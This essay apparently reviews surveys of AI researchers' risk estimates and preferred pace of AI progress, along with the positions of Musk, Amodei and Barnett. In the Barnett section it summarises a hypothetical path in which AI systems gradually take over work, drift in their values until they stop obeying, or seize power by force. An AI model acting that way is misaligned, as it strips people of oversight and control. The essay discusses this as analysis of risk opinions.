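The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally".

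AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The 2023 median and mean below are from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 5% | 10% |
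| Mean estimate | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving 10% or more, all wordings combined | About 47% | 51% |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Prefer much slower progress (included above) | 5% | 9% |
| Prefer the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | 39% | 34% |

The median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of researchers who wanted slower progress hardly changed. The doubling exaggerates the shift in opinion, because most people answer in round numbers and a few changed answers can move the median that far. Those who wanted slower progress did favor a stronger slowdown than before, as the share preferring "much slower" progress nearly doubled.

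In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, but only 34% wanted slower progress. So even if everyone who wanted slower progress had a high estimate, about a third of the people with high estimates would still prefer the current speed or a faster one. If estimates and preferred pace were unrelated, that share would be about two thirds. The published totals don't show the actual share.

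These researchers can't have been thinking that a rival would build the technology anyway, or that nobody could enforce a slowdown, because the 2023 question was about every project changing speed together. They must either have thought that slower progress would do little to reduce the risk, or have wanted AI's benefits enough to accept the risk. The 2023 answers give some support to the second explanation. About two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists, or about a third of all the researchers, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But the question was about optimism, not policy, and a person might be more optimistic about a slower world while opposing the laws needed to bring it about.

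Some researchers may also give a sincere estimate, such as 10%, when surveyed but rarely think about the risk otherwise. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

### What goes with a preferred pace

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people both how dangerous they thought advanced AI was and how soon they wanted it built. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. He asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. For the danger, they rated their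 agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" on a five-point scale, and he did not ask for a p(doom).

One of the strongest correlations in his data was between when people wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risk was. Beliefs about control also correlated with preferred timing. People who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, while those who wanted it never to be built gave 1.8, a large gap of a little more than one standard deviation.

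Even a strong correlation of this kind leaves a lot unexplained. Field drew a link on his chart wherever two answers had a correlation of at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At 0.7, which would be very high for single survey questions, it accounts for about half. A common cause could also explain part of the correlation. Someone who trusts the off switch has a reason both to think the risk is low and to want AGI soon, even if they didn't base the second opinion on the first.

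Most safety researchers in the survey chose "eventually, but not soon", but there were so few of them that the survey provides little evidence about safety researchers in particular. Their average scores are all consistent with a group of seven people, and the industry averages with a group of fourteen.

Field also had each person read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found that opinions barely changed. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried much harder to change people's minds in a study of why they disagree about AI risk. Its 22 participants formed a concerned group, whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and a sceptical group, whose median was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other,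 and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The study explains why people's estimates differ so stubbornly, but not why people with the same estimate choose different strategies.

Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and that nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Only 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be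 bad. If this is one poll, at least a fifth of the researchers wanted to slow down or stop without expecting a bad outcome, unlike the researchers who see a 10% risk and want to keep going.

### Surveys that ask about tolerance and mitigation

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the American government. The specialists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and gave the highest chance they would accept in order to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. Catastrophe meant the deaths of at least 10 million people, according to the survey's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit.

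Most of these estimates were low by the standards of the AI companies. About 60% of the specialists put the risk below 5%, and 61% were at or over their own limit, so at least about a fifth must have been in both groups. Amodei puts the risk at 25% and runs a frontier developer. Tolerance for risk therefore differs widely, at least between these specialists and some of the builders. However, the 61% includes people exactly at their limit, and would include anyone who answered zero to both questions. It also doesn't measure how many of the people over their limit want the United States to stop.

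Other surveys come closer to measuring how much action would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks, collected over three rounds in late 2025. If business continued as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, that number fell to five. This comparison is much more useful for choosing a strategy than a single overall p(doom). But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a low bar, and the comparison doesn't show how much a pause would help.

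In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast several major risks, often under particular scenarios for AI progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Comparing the forecasts across scenarios partly shows how much risk the panel thinks fast progress adds. The panel also estimated the probability that a major government restricts the release of an AI model, which has some bearing on whether a pause is feasible.

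| Survey | Risk question | Question related to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Best pace if all projects change speed together |
| Field | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated | When to build AGI |
| Cybernews poll | Plausibility of a major risk from self-improving AI | Whether to slow development |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Probability of 10 million deaths by 2050 | Highest acceptable risk |
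| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks | The same probability with mitigations |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Major risks under different scenarios | Chance that a government restricts a release |

Each survey covers one or two of the steps between a person's estimate of catastrophe and their choice of strategy. None appears to have asked the same people about all of the steps, or to have asked respondents how much difference they think their own work makes. That last question matters most for someone deciding whether to join Anthropic or PauseAI.

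Staff at frontier developers are also scarce in these samples. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it has too few of them because their employers now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The employees' letter of July 2026 can't replace a poll, because it collected no estimates and nobody counted the colleagues who declined to sign.

### Musk's positions since 2023

Musk has publicly supported slowing AI down twice in three and a half years, while building his own AI company. In March 2023 he signed the open letter in favor of a six-month pause. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would build AI in what he hoped was a good way.

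At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Elon Musk said that he would want to be alive to see even a bad outcome from AI, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to that possibility. In September 2026 he responded to Dario Amodei's essay about slowing down with "Dario is right". Outlook India points out that he did not support any specific policy, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build its infrastructure faster.

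His stated estimate of the risk doesn't explain these moves. Axios reported it as up to 20% in 2025, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as 10–30%. Both figures date from after the letter, so his estimate may have changed in 2023, but the reason he gave for building was that a pause seemed unrealistic. If that was his reason, he may never have changed his mind. Someone who would like everyone to slow down, and who builds because they won't, could have signed the letter, founded xAI and endorsed Amodei's essay without contradicting himself. Hassabis takes much the same position.

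The Grok 4 remark suggests that Musk also tolerates the risk better than most people. But commercial interest would explain his conduct just as well. A six-month halt in 2023 would have held OpenAI back while a company without a model caught up, and slower development of frontier models in 2026 would still help any company that wasn't leading. We could tell these explanations apart if Musk had to choose whether to accept a binding slowdown while xAI was ahead, but he hasn't yet had to.

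Amodei also changed his position on slowing down without announcing a new p(doom). He attributes the change to what researchers can now learn from the models. Christiano and Carlsmith took posts connected with AI companies because they hoped to influence the companies, and neither claimed that the danger had become small.

### Barnett's forecast and his judgement of it

In 2023 Matthew Barnett described what he thought was the most likely path to AI doom. AI systems would gradually take over nearly all work, people would retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles, and the systems would slowly drift in their values until they stopped obeying. He called this somewhat likely and very bad, and wasn't sure what to do about it. He put the probability at no more than 50%, mainly because people might use AI to foresee and prevent it.

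Two years later Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of work, and was writing in favour of faster progress. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, compared the two positions and found that Barnett's forecast was much the same, but he now considered that future good instead of very bad and wanted to bring it about sooner. Kulveit also noticed that Barnett now treated it as inevitable, although in 2023 he had explained how people might avoid it. Kulveit thought this supported the suspicion that clever people find justifications for what they are already doing.

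Another participant in the discussion had the impression that Barnett and his co-founders held similar views well before they started the company, in which case the company can't have produced those views. Barnett said that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit inferred. He still largely agreed with his old comment but thought he had worded it badly, because he hadn't distinguished between AI systems seizing power by force and people handing over power peacefully through law and trade. He considers the first bad but unlikely, and the second probably good or at least neutral.

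The distinction could change his p(doom) greatly without changing his forecast. Suppose he gives a peaceful handover a 30% probability and a violent one 3% (these numbers are invented). His p(doom) is 33% if both count as doom, and 3% if only the violent one does. He is therefore a poor example of someone who changed strategy at a constant p(doom), but his case shows how much p(doom) depends on which futures a person regards as a loss.

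The cause of the change is harder to identify. Barnett's 2023 comment supports Kulveit, since it shows that he was not firmly enthusiastic about this future two years before the debate. But a short comment may not contain everything he believed, and people can start a company because their views have changed.

### Selection, stated reasons and a better survey

These cases are few, and they drew attention because the people who changed course were famous. An engineer who changed jobs after their p(doom) rose from 5% to 30% would be unlikely to get press coverage, though such cases would be evidence that estimates guide action. The accounts also rely on the reasons people give for their own choices. Musk, for example, has an incentive to say that he builds AI because a pause is unrealistic, whether or not that is his main motive.

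Surveys have a similar problem with who answers. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If researchers with estimates of 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 51% of respondents who gave such estimates would correspond to only 34% of everyone invited. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they couldn't compare opinions about extinction because they didn't know those of people who hadn't responded. Selection can have a large effect. Before an event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to almost the same extinction question was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The organisers had added a condition that AI development was "unimpeded", which would also have raised the answers.

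People also choose jobs that fit their views, and working there can then change those views. Suppose 200 researchers all put the risk at 20%, and half of them believe that a careful company lowers it. A company hires 60 believers and 20 doubters, and after a year among their colleagues, 10 of the doubters change their minds. A survey would now find that 70 of the 80 employees believe in the company. Ten of them would believe in it because they work there, though someone reading the survey could easily conclude that all 70 took the job because of their belief.

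A better survey would question people before they chose a job and follow them for several years. It would fix one outcome and one deadline, then ask for:

- the risk with and without a specified pause
- the chance of that pause
- the highest risk the person would accept for AI's benefits
- how far they think one more careful company, or one more campaign, would change the risk.

The survey could also include an experiment that asks a random half of the participants to suppose that every rival would stop if their own company did, and the other half to suppose that none would. If the first half were much less willing to build, that would show that willingness to build depends heavily on what people expect rivals to do. Reliably detecting a difference of 15 percentage points would take roughly 170 people in each half, or about 3,400 invitations in total at the usual response rate. The researchers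 could repeat the experiment with the other beliefs, such as whether a careful company lowers the risk, to see which one changes the most answers.
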